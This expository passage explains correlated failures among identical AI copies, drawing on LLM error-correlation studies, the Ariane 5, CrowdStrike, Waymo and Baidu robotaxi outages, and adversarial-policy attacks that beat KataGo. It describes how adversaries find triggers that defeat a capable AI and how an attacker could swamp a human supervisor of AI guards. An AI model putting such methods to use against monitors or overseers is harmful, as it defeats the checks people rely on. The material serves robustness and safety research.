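The effective number measures how much a group gains from averaging, but it can be badly misleading as a guide to the chance that all members fail. Ten guards with p = 0.05 and c = 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7 independent guards for averaging. The chance of 2.7 independent guards all failing would be about 0.05²·⁷, or 0.03%. The actual chance that all ten fail is 1.5%, fifty times higher.

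Two groups can also have the same effective number but very different chances of total failure. Suppose the guards never fail on clear nights, but 15% of nights are foggy, and on a foggy night each guard independently fails with probability one third. Each guard still fails 5% of the time, and the error correlation is still about 0.3, but all ten fail together only about 3 times in a million, instead of 1.5% of the time. If the developer added many more guards, the chance of losing a majority to fog would fall towards zero, while the chance of losing one to a common input would stay at 1.5%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) makes the same point about majority votes, whose limit depends on the whole pattern of failures and can't be determined from the correlation between pairs alone.

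In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Multiple-choice tests can hide these shared failures, because when many models guess among a few options, one of them will probably be right by luck. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on ten of the same questions.

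### Ten copies in a prediction market

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how much copies of a language model gain from pooling their judgements. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in the answers they think are correct, and an answer's price is the group's estimate of how likely it is to be correct. Pooling works best when traders make different errors, since these tend to cancel out.

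Most of the experiments used copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Ten copies started with $100 each and traded on 50 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They traded in random order over three rounds per question. Each copy saw the current price, stated its confidence in an answer, and bought shares if its confidence was higher than the price. Copies kept their winnings, so the accurate ones had more to spend on later questions.

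The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. They were all right or all wrong much more often than independent traders would have been. The market was correct 67.6% of the time and a single copy working alone 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. In markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, and the equivalent number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5, close to the ceiling of 1/0.70 = 1.43.

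All the copies saw the same questions, so deterministic copies answering independently of the market would have had a correlation of 1. These copies chose their words partly at random, so they sometimes gave different answers. The market may have added some correlation, because the traders watched the same prices. When the researchers ran copies of Llama separately, the correlation was 0.59. It was higher for the other three models they tested, reaching 0.83 for Mistral 7B.

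### The effect of preference training

Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training. Developers usually train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then do preference training, in which they show the model pairs of answers and adjust its weights so that it favours the better one.

The Allen Institute for AI released its open Tulu 3 models in versions from before and after preference training. Preference training raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the model with 8 billion weights, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the model with 70 billion. The correlation rose even more in a pair of models from Princeton, from 0.18 to 0.64. But the earlier Princeton model answered only 54% of questions correctly, hardly better than guessing, so its correlation may have been low partly because many of its answers were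 close to random.

The researchers' explanation is that preference training concentrates a model's answers on the kind that scored best. A model that used to give either of two answers to a question will, after training, give the same one nearly every time, and so will its copies. This can make each copy more accurate. The larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 68% to 78%, even as its copies' judgements became less independent.

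### What reduced the correlation

Begin and colleagues tried several ways of making the traders less alike. In one market, they told the ten copies to take different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. In another, they ran the copies at different temperatures.

| Ten copies of Llama | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions and temperature | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70% |
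| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.1 | 73% |
| Different temperatures | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66% |

Giving the copies different roles produced the best result, although the gain in accuracy was within the margin of error. The benefit may not carry over to other tasks. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that assigning copies different reasoning strategies did not work for competition mathematics.

Raising the temperature of every copy from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and had little effect on accuracy. Raising it to 1.5 reduced the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%. A low correlation is therefore not always a good sign, because adding random errors to each copy makes the copies less alike without correcting the errors they share.

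Mixing models had the largest effect. Traders running different models had an error correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for traders running the same model. If all ten traders ran different models, they would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. A group with five copies each of two models would gain less, because 20 of its 45 pairs would be copies of each other. With the correlations Begin and colleagues measured for Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, this group would be worth just under 2.

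The study has two important limits. It used small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights in most experiments and never more than 70 billion. Its questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Models trained on the same false claims tend to repeat them, so the correlation may be lower on other subjects.

Studies of other models and questions suggest that the main finding is not limited to this test. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one of the stronger models of 2026, and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly, and collected 2.5 million answers. Averaging the estimates of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the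 copies' estimates for each question had been as likely to be too high as too low, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%.

After three rounds of debate, the copies' estimates were 93% less spread out, but the error they shared had hardly changed. They had mostly converged on their original average answer. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with groups of copies, though no mixture did better than the most accurate model in it.

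### Errors shared by different models

Even different AI models have a lot in common. Some researchers suspect that models from competing companies are in practice becoming a monoculture, a population in which most members use the same design.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied the answers of more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the two models agreed 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would have agreed a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

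Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer. So were accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if they have nothing in common, so the paper counted only agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce. If the trend continues, replacing some copies with another company's model will protect a group less than it once did.

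Kim and colleagues simulated how this could affect job applicants. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms each used a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The difference shows how similar the models' choices were. Not all of that similarity was error, since some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and good judges would also have rejected them.

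A lower correlation does not always mean many fewer joint errors. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of r, they are both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term depends only on how often each model is wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to study pairs of models judging whether claims were true, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the judgements, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors and the rest came from how often each model was wrong,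 so a checker from another company helps little if it is less accurate than the one it replaces.

### Are some questions just hard?

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard for everyone. Two students with different teachers will both tend to miss the hardest question in an exam. Eckhardt and Lee showed that such differences in difficulty alone are enough to produce correlated errors.

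*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper, supports this explanation. Zinner applied Goel and colleagues' measure to 27,842 questions and found a median agreement between models of 0.498, well above chance. After Zinner adjusted for each question's difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018, or practically zero. The historical data covered 395 models, but only about 4% of the possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to compare. When Zinner put 1,500 new questions to ten models, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

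The strongest work on the question is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from two leaderboards, including one that Kim and colleagues had used. They used a method from educational testing to predict how likely each model was to answer a question correctly, based on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. They then checked whether the models' errors were more correlated than these predictions implied. They also gave each wrong option its own difficulty, since a tempting wrong answer can attract many models that have nothing else in common. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

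But this adjustment can hide a real monoculture. The method has no independent measure of how hard a question is, so it estimates difficulty from how many models get the question wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the remaining correlation looked like random noise. As they added models from other companies, a correlation among OpenAI's models emerged. With only similar models in the analysis, their shared errors had made the questions seem harder instead of showing up as correlation.

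This problem would be worst with identical copies. If every respondent in the data were a copy of the same deterministic model, they would all get each question right or all get it wrong. The method would class every question as very easy or impossible, leaving no correlation to explain. Jo and colleagues prove more generally that an analyst who allows enough hidden differences between questions can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend deciding in advance what should count as ordinary difficulty and including a wide range of models. They concluded that the leaderboard with more varied models showed some real monoculture, because the models fell into groups that seemed to reflect who had made them rather than what they were good at.

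If an input in the failure region reaches all ten guards, they all fail, whether or not another company's model would have failed too. But the cause of the joint failure matters when the developer chooses a remedy. If every available design fails on that input, replacing half of the guards with a different model won't help, and using identical copies didn't add to the risk in that case. The risk added by using copies is how much more often they fail together than a group of different but equally good designs would.

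Fortuna and Bertalanič's results give a rough idea of that loss for ordinary questions. Across questions, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from two different models. Thirty copies were therefore worth about 1.1 independent agents, while thirty answers with the lower correlation would be worth about 1.65. Nearly all of the correlation between copies came from the model's average error on each question. Once that average was subtracted, the copies' remaining errors were essentially uncorrelated. All the models shared much of this average error, and the researchers could not say whether the shared part came from similar training data or from the questions themselves.

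An attacker can use a question that most models may find easy, such as whether a van's colours prove who is driving it, as long as the guards' model gets it wrong. Studies of difficulty on ordinary questions are therefore weak evidence of how copies will fare under attack. Zinner examined shared disturbances separately. Giving several models the same false evidence had a modest effect in an older group of models and no clear effect in a newer one, but a severe conflict in their instructions made the models fail together more than four times as often.

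## When one event stops many copies: software and robotaxis

Shared disturbances have stopped real machines as well as test models, and this can happen without an attack or an intelligent system. Computer security researchers were arguing about the danger of identical software two decades before companies ran thousands of copies of one AI model.

### The Microsoft monoculture

In 2002, Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold for consumer computers in the United States. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that this made society vulnerable to a single attack. In their view, an attack on computers can threaten a whole society either by hitting a unique and indispensable machine, such as one that handles emergency calls, or by spreading out of control between ordinary machines. Defenders know where the unique machines are and can concentrate on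 protecting them, but can't do the same for millions of home computers.

Geer described how such a cascade works in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), an exchange with Dave Aucsmith. Each computer that a worm (a program that copies itself across a network) takes over begins to attack others. The worm has to find a weakness in each kind of computer, so when all the computers are alike, it only has to find ones it hasn't yet attacked. Nimda and Slammer, two worms of the time, spread fast for this reason.

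Geer and colleagues compared the remedy to farming. A farmer who grows several crops won't lose them all to one blight, but planting more fields of the same crop doesn't give that protection. Likewise, a spare computer helps with random faults, because it will probably still be working when the main one breaks, but it helps little against an attack that can reach both.

Aucsmith replied that diversity is expensive. He noted that airlines standardise their fleets because that makes aircraft cheaper to buy, run and maintain, even though one design defect could then ground the whole fleet. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, argued that every popular system has flaws and attracts attackers, so a company with several systems has to deal with the flaws of all of them. Of 29 security advisories that a US response team had issued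 the year before, 16 involved Linux or other open-source software. Gartenberg thought the real weakness was that computers are connected to each other. Geer agreed that a Linux monoculture "would be just as bad."

Gartenberg worried about the chance that something would fail, while Geer worried about the chance that everything would fail at once. The damage from an attack also depends on both how connected the machines are and how similar they are. If an attack can reach a fraction q of all machines and works on a fraction s of those it reaches, it disables q × s of all machines. For example, an attack that reaches 80% of machines and works on 90% of those disables 72%. Halving either figure cuts the loss to 36%. Firewalls lower q and diversity lowers s, so the better investment depends on which is cheaper to reduce.

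Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider viewed uniformity more favourably in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They pointed out that many attacks exploit careless settings instead of flaws in the software. A monoculture is a good defence against such attacks because administrators who have only one system to learn can configure it properly on every machine. It remains exposed to attacks on software flaws, so they recommended varying the copies automatically. They concluded that a monoculture with this variation was a sensible choice.

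### Ariane 5 and its backup

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket, carrying four scientific satellites, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reported on the cause that July.

The Ariane 5 rocket carried two units that measured its position and motion, one in use and one as a backup. They had identical hardware and software. Both calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that could not hold a value above 32,767. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times faster, so the number became too large. The conversion failed, and the unit in use shut down. The flight computer could not switch to the backup, which had failed less than a tenth of a second earlier for the same reason.

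The failed unit then sent out diagnostic data. The flight computer treated the data as real measurements and turned the engine nozzles sharply to correct an error that had not occurred. The rocket swung off course, began to break apart and destroyed itself. The calculation that caused the failure had no purpose after lift-off, but the engineers had left it running because Ariane 4 had once needed it.

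The two units had the same design and, because they were on the same rocket, received almost the same data, so the backup was useless against this fault. The software's record on Ariane 4 gave no warning because that rocket never gained speed fast enough to produce the number that caused the failure. The board found that the engineers had planned for random hardware failures. Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the other one is probably healthy, but here it left the rocket with no working unit. The board thought the units should have kept supplying their best estimates. Nothing aboard limited the damage, but the rocket had no crew and nobody was hurt.

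### The CrowdStrike update

Computers in different offices differ from each other more than two units on one rocket do, and in July 2024 those differences determined which computers kept working. The US security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a small file describing new behaviour to look for.

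CrowdStrike explained the fault in a root cause analysis that August. The type of file it had sent could refer to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon had never needed to read it. The new file required a particular value, so Falcon read past the end of its data. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, so the monoculture that mattered was Falcon rather than Windows.

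The machines that escaped did so for several reasons:

- Macs and Linux computers running Falcon did not receive the file, which was for Windows only.
- Windows computers with a version of Falcon older than 7.11 did not have the feature that the file used.
- Computers with the vulnerable version escaped if they were switched off or offline until 05:27 UTC, when CrowdStrike withdrew the file.

Customers could keep Falcon a version or two behind the newest release as a precaution, but this setting did not delay files of this kind. CrowdStrike had also sent the file to all its customers at once. Sending it to a small group first would have revealed the fault while affecting far fewer machines, and the company has since adopted that practice. Birman and Schneider saw the ability to manage every machine in the same way as the advantage of a monoculture, but it also allowed one mistake to reach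 millions of machines within 78 minutes.

Withdrawing the file kept other machines from crashing but did not fix most of those already down. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so a technician had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. One technician can easily repair a few computers a day this way, but not a thousand. CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its Windows customers' machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes began.

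### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of cars on those streets, all driven by the same system. The blackout therefore tested how one system handles the same problem in many places at once.

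Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. If a car is unsure, it sends a request to a remote assistant and waits for the answer. The assistant advises the car on the safest action but does not take over the driving (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

Most of the time this worked. In Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation rose sharply and formed a backlog, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for answers. The main events, according to the power company, Waymo and the city, were these:

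| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 1:09 p.m. | The power company records a significant outage |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for remote confirmation rise far above the usual number |
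| 5:28 p.m. | Emergency staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service, and the staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stalled cars |

The cars ran the same policy at two in the afternoon as at six in the evening, but they had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. By evening, the streets were more congested. The sun had also set at about five, which may have made unlit junctions harder to judge, although Waymo does not give this as a reason. Because these conditions changed too, the timing cannot show how much of the trouble came from many cars requesting help at once. Waymo does describe the backlog of requests as a central cause.

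### How many cars stalled

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its robotaxis drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help, an average of about two per car. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled. That figure cannot be right, because Axios put Waymo's whole fleet in the city at about 1,000. The authority seems to have counted stops as cars.

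The 1,593 stops also included some that were not at dark signals. Waymo said that congestion, other people's erratic driving or ordinary traffic conditions caused some of them, and that without reviewing each stop it could not be certain the car had needed help. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each long stop.

In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, which SFCTA put at 63 or more. That is few compared with 7,000 crossings, but where a car stalls can matter more than how many stall. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes a public transit vehicle that lost 41 minutes and an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because of a disabled Waymo. Another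 Waymo blocked a unit on its way to an active fire. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and it believes staff were too busy to record many others.

### Running out of help

Waymo's account suggests that the cars sent too many requests for remote help, although experts initially told Axios that the blackout had probably cut the cars' mobile connection to their remote assistants. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended the service earlier.

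Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. It would not give the ratio of assistants to cars. If all 70 had been on duty and helping only the cars in the blackout area, there would have been one assistant for every 12 cars. The real ratio that evening was probably worse, since Waymo also operated in other cities.

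A company needs few assistants if its cars run into difficulty independently of one another. In a fleet of 800 cars, if each car drives for an average of 100 minutes before it needs advice, and each answer takes one assistant one minute, about eight cars will need help at any moment. If their requests are independent, more than 20 cars will need help at once only about one time in 10,000, so 20 assistants would seem to be enough.

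Now suppose the company has 70 assistants and a blackout makes each car need advice after 10 minutes of driving instead of 100. With all 800 cars moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, and the assistants can answer only 70. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue grows until the moving cars send just as many requests as the assistants can answer:

cars that can keep moving = assistants × driving time between requests / time per answer

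With these figures, 70 × 10 / 1 = 700 cars keep moving and 100 stand still. But assistants may also need longer to judge a crowded, unlit junction. If each answer takes two minutes, only 350 cars can keep moving. The other 450 stand still, and each stop lasts about 13 minutes. Once the assistants are fully occupied, a modest increase in answer time can stop much of the fleet.

These cars can fail together even if each one reads traffic lights and judges gaps correctly. Waiting for advice is a good choice if the answer comes in seconds but not if it takes 13 minutes, and the car may see the same junction either way. A single policy's failure region therefore doesn't fully describe the danger, because whether an action is wrong can depend on how many other copies are taking it. A developer who tested one car at a time might find that it handled dark signals almost perfectly, but a fleet of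 such cars could still overwhelm the assistants they all rely on.

The cars would not have to be identical to overload a shared call centre, since a blackout could confuse vehicles from different companies too. But identical copies have the same threshold for asking for help, so they tend to ask at the same time.

The order in which remote assistants help stopped cars also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the cars' software and the remote assistants handle each vehicle separately. Assistants who answer requests in the order they arrive may spend their time on a car that is still blocked by another.

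When the remote assistants fell behind, city dispatchers had to turn to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. They called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, according to SFMTA. One call lasted 53 minutes. Police officers and firefighters moved some of the cars themselves, although the same blackout had already made them busier than usual. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%.

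Earlier, during an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. In December the mayor again had to contact the company himself.

The damage was limited because most of the cars eventually drove on, Waymo stopped taking new passengers, and two thirds of the city kept power. An earthquake might affect the whole city.

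Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there more information, so fewer of them need to request help. This uses the same similarity that caused the trouble, because if hundreds of copies send nearly the same request, one person's answer can serve many of them.

The ten guards could have the same weakness. Suppose they must call a human supervisor whenever they are unsure about a visitor. The rule is sensible for each guard, but if ten unusual visitors arrived together, most of the guards could be left waiting for the supervisor. An attacker could keep the supervisor busy this way without deceiving any of the guards.

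Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Each car has its own battery, but a traffic jam can keep many of them on the road longer than planned.

### Wuhan

A more sudden failure occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the city. A traffic police officer said at least 100 were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped on elevated expressways, and other drivers rear-ended some of them. Police reported no injuries.

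One passenger interviewed for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) spent nearly two hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes. The passenger repeatedly tried and failed to reach customer service, and after about half an hour an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's central system was a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software.

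*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also attributes the stoppage to a lost connection, which it says triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. It cites no official source. Baidu had still not explained the cause when FintecDaily published *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) in September.

If that explanation is right, the cars in Wuhan would have lost something they all depended on, so differences between streets would have done little to protect them. In San Francisco, Waymo's assistants could still answer, though too slowly, and cars that did not need them could keep driving. The Wuhan cars also shared a poor response to the loss. Stopping at once may be safest on a quiet side street, but not on an expressway. The Ariane units had a similar rule, which shut them down when they could have kept supplying estimates.

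A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require a self-driving system to find a reasonable course of action by itself when communications are unstable or remote help fails. Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed shut for about four months before resuming in some outlying districts. The outage also affected other companies. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that regulators had suspended new permits, and shares in two rival operators fell.

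### When the cars fail one by one

A shared flaw can also take a whole fleet out of service without making every car fail. In November 2026 Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars because they could enter freeway lanes closed for construction. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three more cars drove into closed lanes a few days later.

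Most of the cars avoided closed lanes because they were on different routes, much as some computers avoided the CrowdStrike file because they were switched off. But nobody could be sure which car would fail next. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that California's regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Aucsmith had said that airlines accept the same risk when they standardise their aircraft, since a defect found in a few can ground them all.

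## How an adversary finds a trick that works on a strong AI

The robotaxis in San Francisco and the computers that ran CrowdStrike's software stopped by accident. An adversary who wants to make identical copies fail has to find a trigger first, and even a very capable AI can have one worth finding. The most detailed evidence comes from the board game Go, in which a program far stronger than any human lost almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

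### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The weaker player may start with several extra stones on the board, called handicap stones.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019. Its neural network takes in a position and estimates the chance of winning and the probability of each possible next move. KataGo then searches through possible continuations, using the network to judge the resulting positions. Each step of this search is called a visit, and more visits generally make KataGo stronger. It learned by self-play, playing against itself many times and adjusting its weights after each batch of games. *Adversarial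 Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) estimated that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move.

### Training an opponent against a fixed copy

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could run an unchanging copy of KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but they did not let the adversary use the network's weights. Anyone who can run a program on their own computer has at least this much access to it.

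The adversary started with random weights and would have lost to any competent player at first, so the researchers first trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo, which KataGo's developers had published. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more before each move. They trained the adversary only on its own moves, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

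When a program that learns by self-play searches ahead, it picks its opponent's moves the same way it picks its own. The adversary instead used its copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, much as identical copies predict one another. Better predictions made the attack stronger. Against KataGo with 8 visits, one early adversary won 15% of its games when it predicted replies from the network alone and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search.

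That early adversary won with a trick that relied on passing. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass. The adversary left stray stones in areas that KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed as if those stones were already lost. They still counted under the scoring rules for computer Go, so the adversary passed too and won. After its final move, KataGo estimated on average that it was about 135 points ahead, when it was one move from losing by 86. The trick won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and finding it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

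The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. They repeated the training against the repaired program and found a different trick that was much harder to remove. This second round of training took 2,223 days of computing on one graphics processor, or about a week on 300. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later put it at 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), using a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

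### The ring

The new trick led KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then lose the whole ring. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed in detail, the adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. At move 20, the adversary began a small group of stones that looked doomed, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring of connected stones. Starting at move 74, the adversary took more than a hundred moves to surround the ring from the outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, and the adversary captured the ring.

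In most of these games KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Giving it more time to search reduced the adversary's success but did not end it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

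Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, returned to the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five positions.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise a poor player. Amateurs beat it, including a novice on the team, and it had a beginner's ranking after more than 2,300 public games on the KGS Go server. The adversary therefore won by exploiting one weakness, and its wins are a poor measure of KataGo's general strength.

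Positions with such rings are part of KataGo's failure region, and the trigger is a way of playing that leads to them. Unlike the painted van, which only has to appear at the gate, this trigger required KataGo to place most of the fatal stones itself. The adversary could make that happen because it could predict KataGo's replies.

### Other programs and a human player

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, so the wins suggest that both programs share KataGo's flaw. But the adversary nearly always beat KataGo, and it did much worse against these similarly trained programs partly because it was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves. Even versions of KataGo from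 different stages of its training had partly different weaknesses. An attacker with an automated trick would therefore find another copy of the same AI a much easier target than an AI with a similar design.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, did far better after studying the adversary's games and learning to build the trap without help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that the team had no connection with, and also won after giving the bot three, five and nine handicap stones. A professional with a nine-stone head start would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine. With the same method, Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players later beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

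Pelrine could adapt the idea to each program's replies, which the adversary could not do. Different designs therefore protect better against an attacker who only repeats a trick than against one who understands it. Keeping a program private may also not be enough, because people could learn the trick on an open program and then use it on FineArt, whose code is not public.

### Three attempts at a defence

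A person can explain the ring to a beginner in a few minutes, so the flaw looks easy to fix. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each defended program.

KataGo's developers had already begun the simplest defense in December 2022, when they started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further against a version of KataGo from May 2023, and the retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions, which had received over twice as much training on rings, and beat those too.

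One of the new adversaries found a trick without a ring, setting up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal, which saved a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost. In February 2024 KataGo's developers added examples of this "gift" attack and of a newer ring attack to its training. Another adversary beat the resulting version with a larger, longer ring.

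For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo usually won over 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against. But the ninth adversary still beat the ninth KataGo in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, not used in the earlier rounds, won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. The defence also weakened KataGo in ordinary play, where the original version beat the defended one in 66% of games.

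The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and might therefore have trouble recognising a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of top human players, but the original adversary still won 2.5% of games against it, and a retrained one won 78%.

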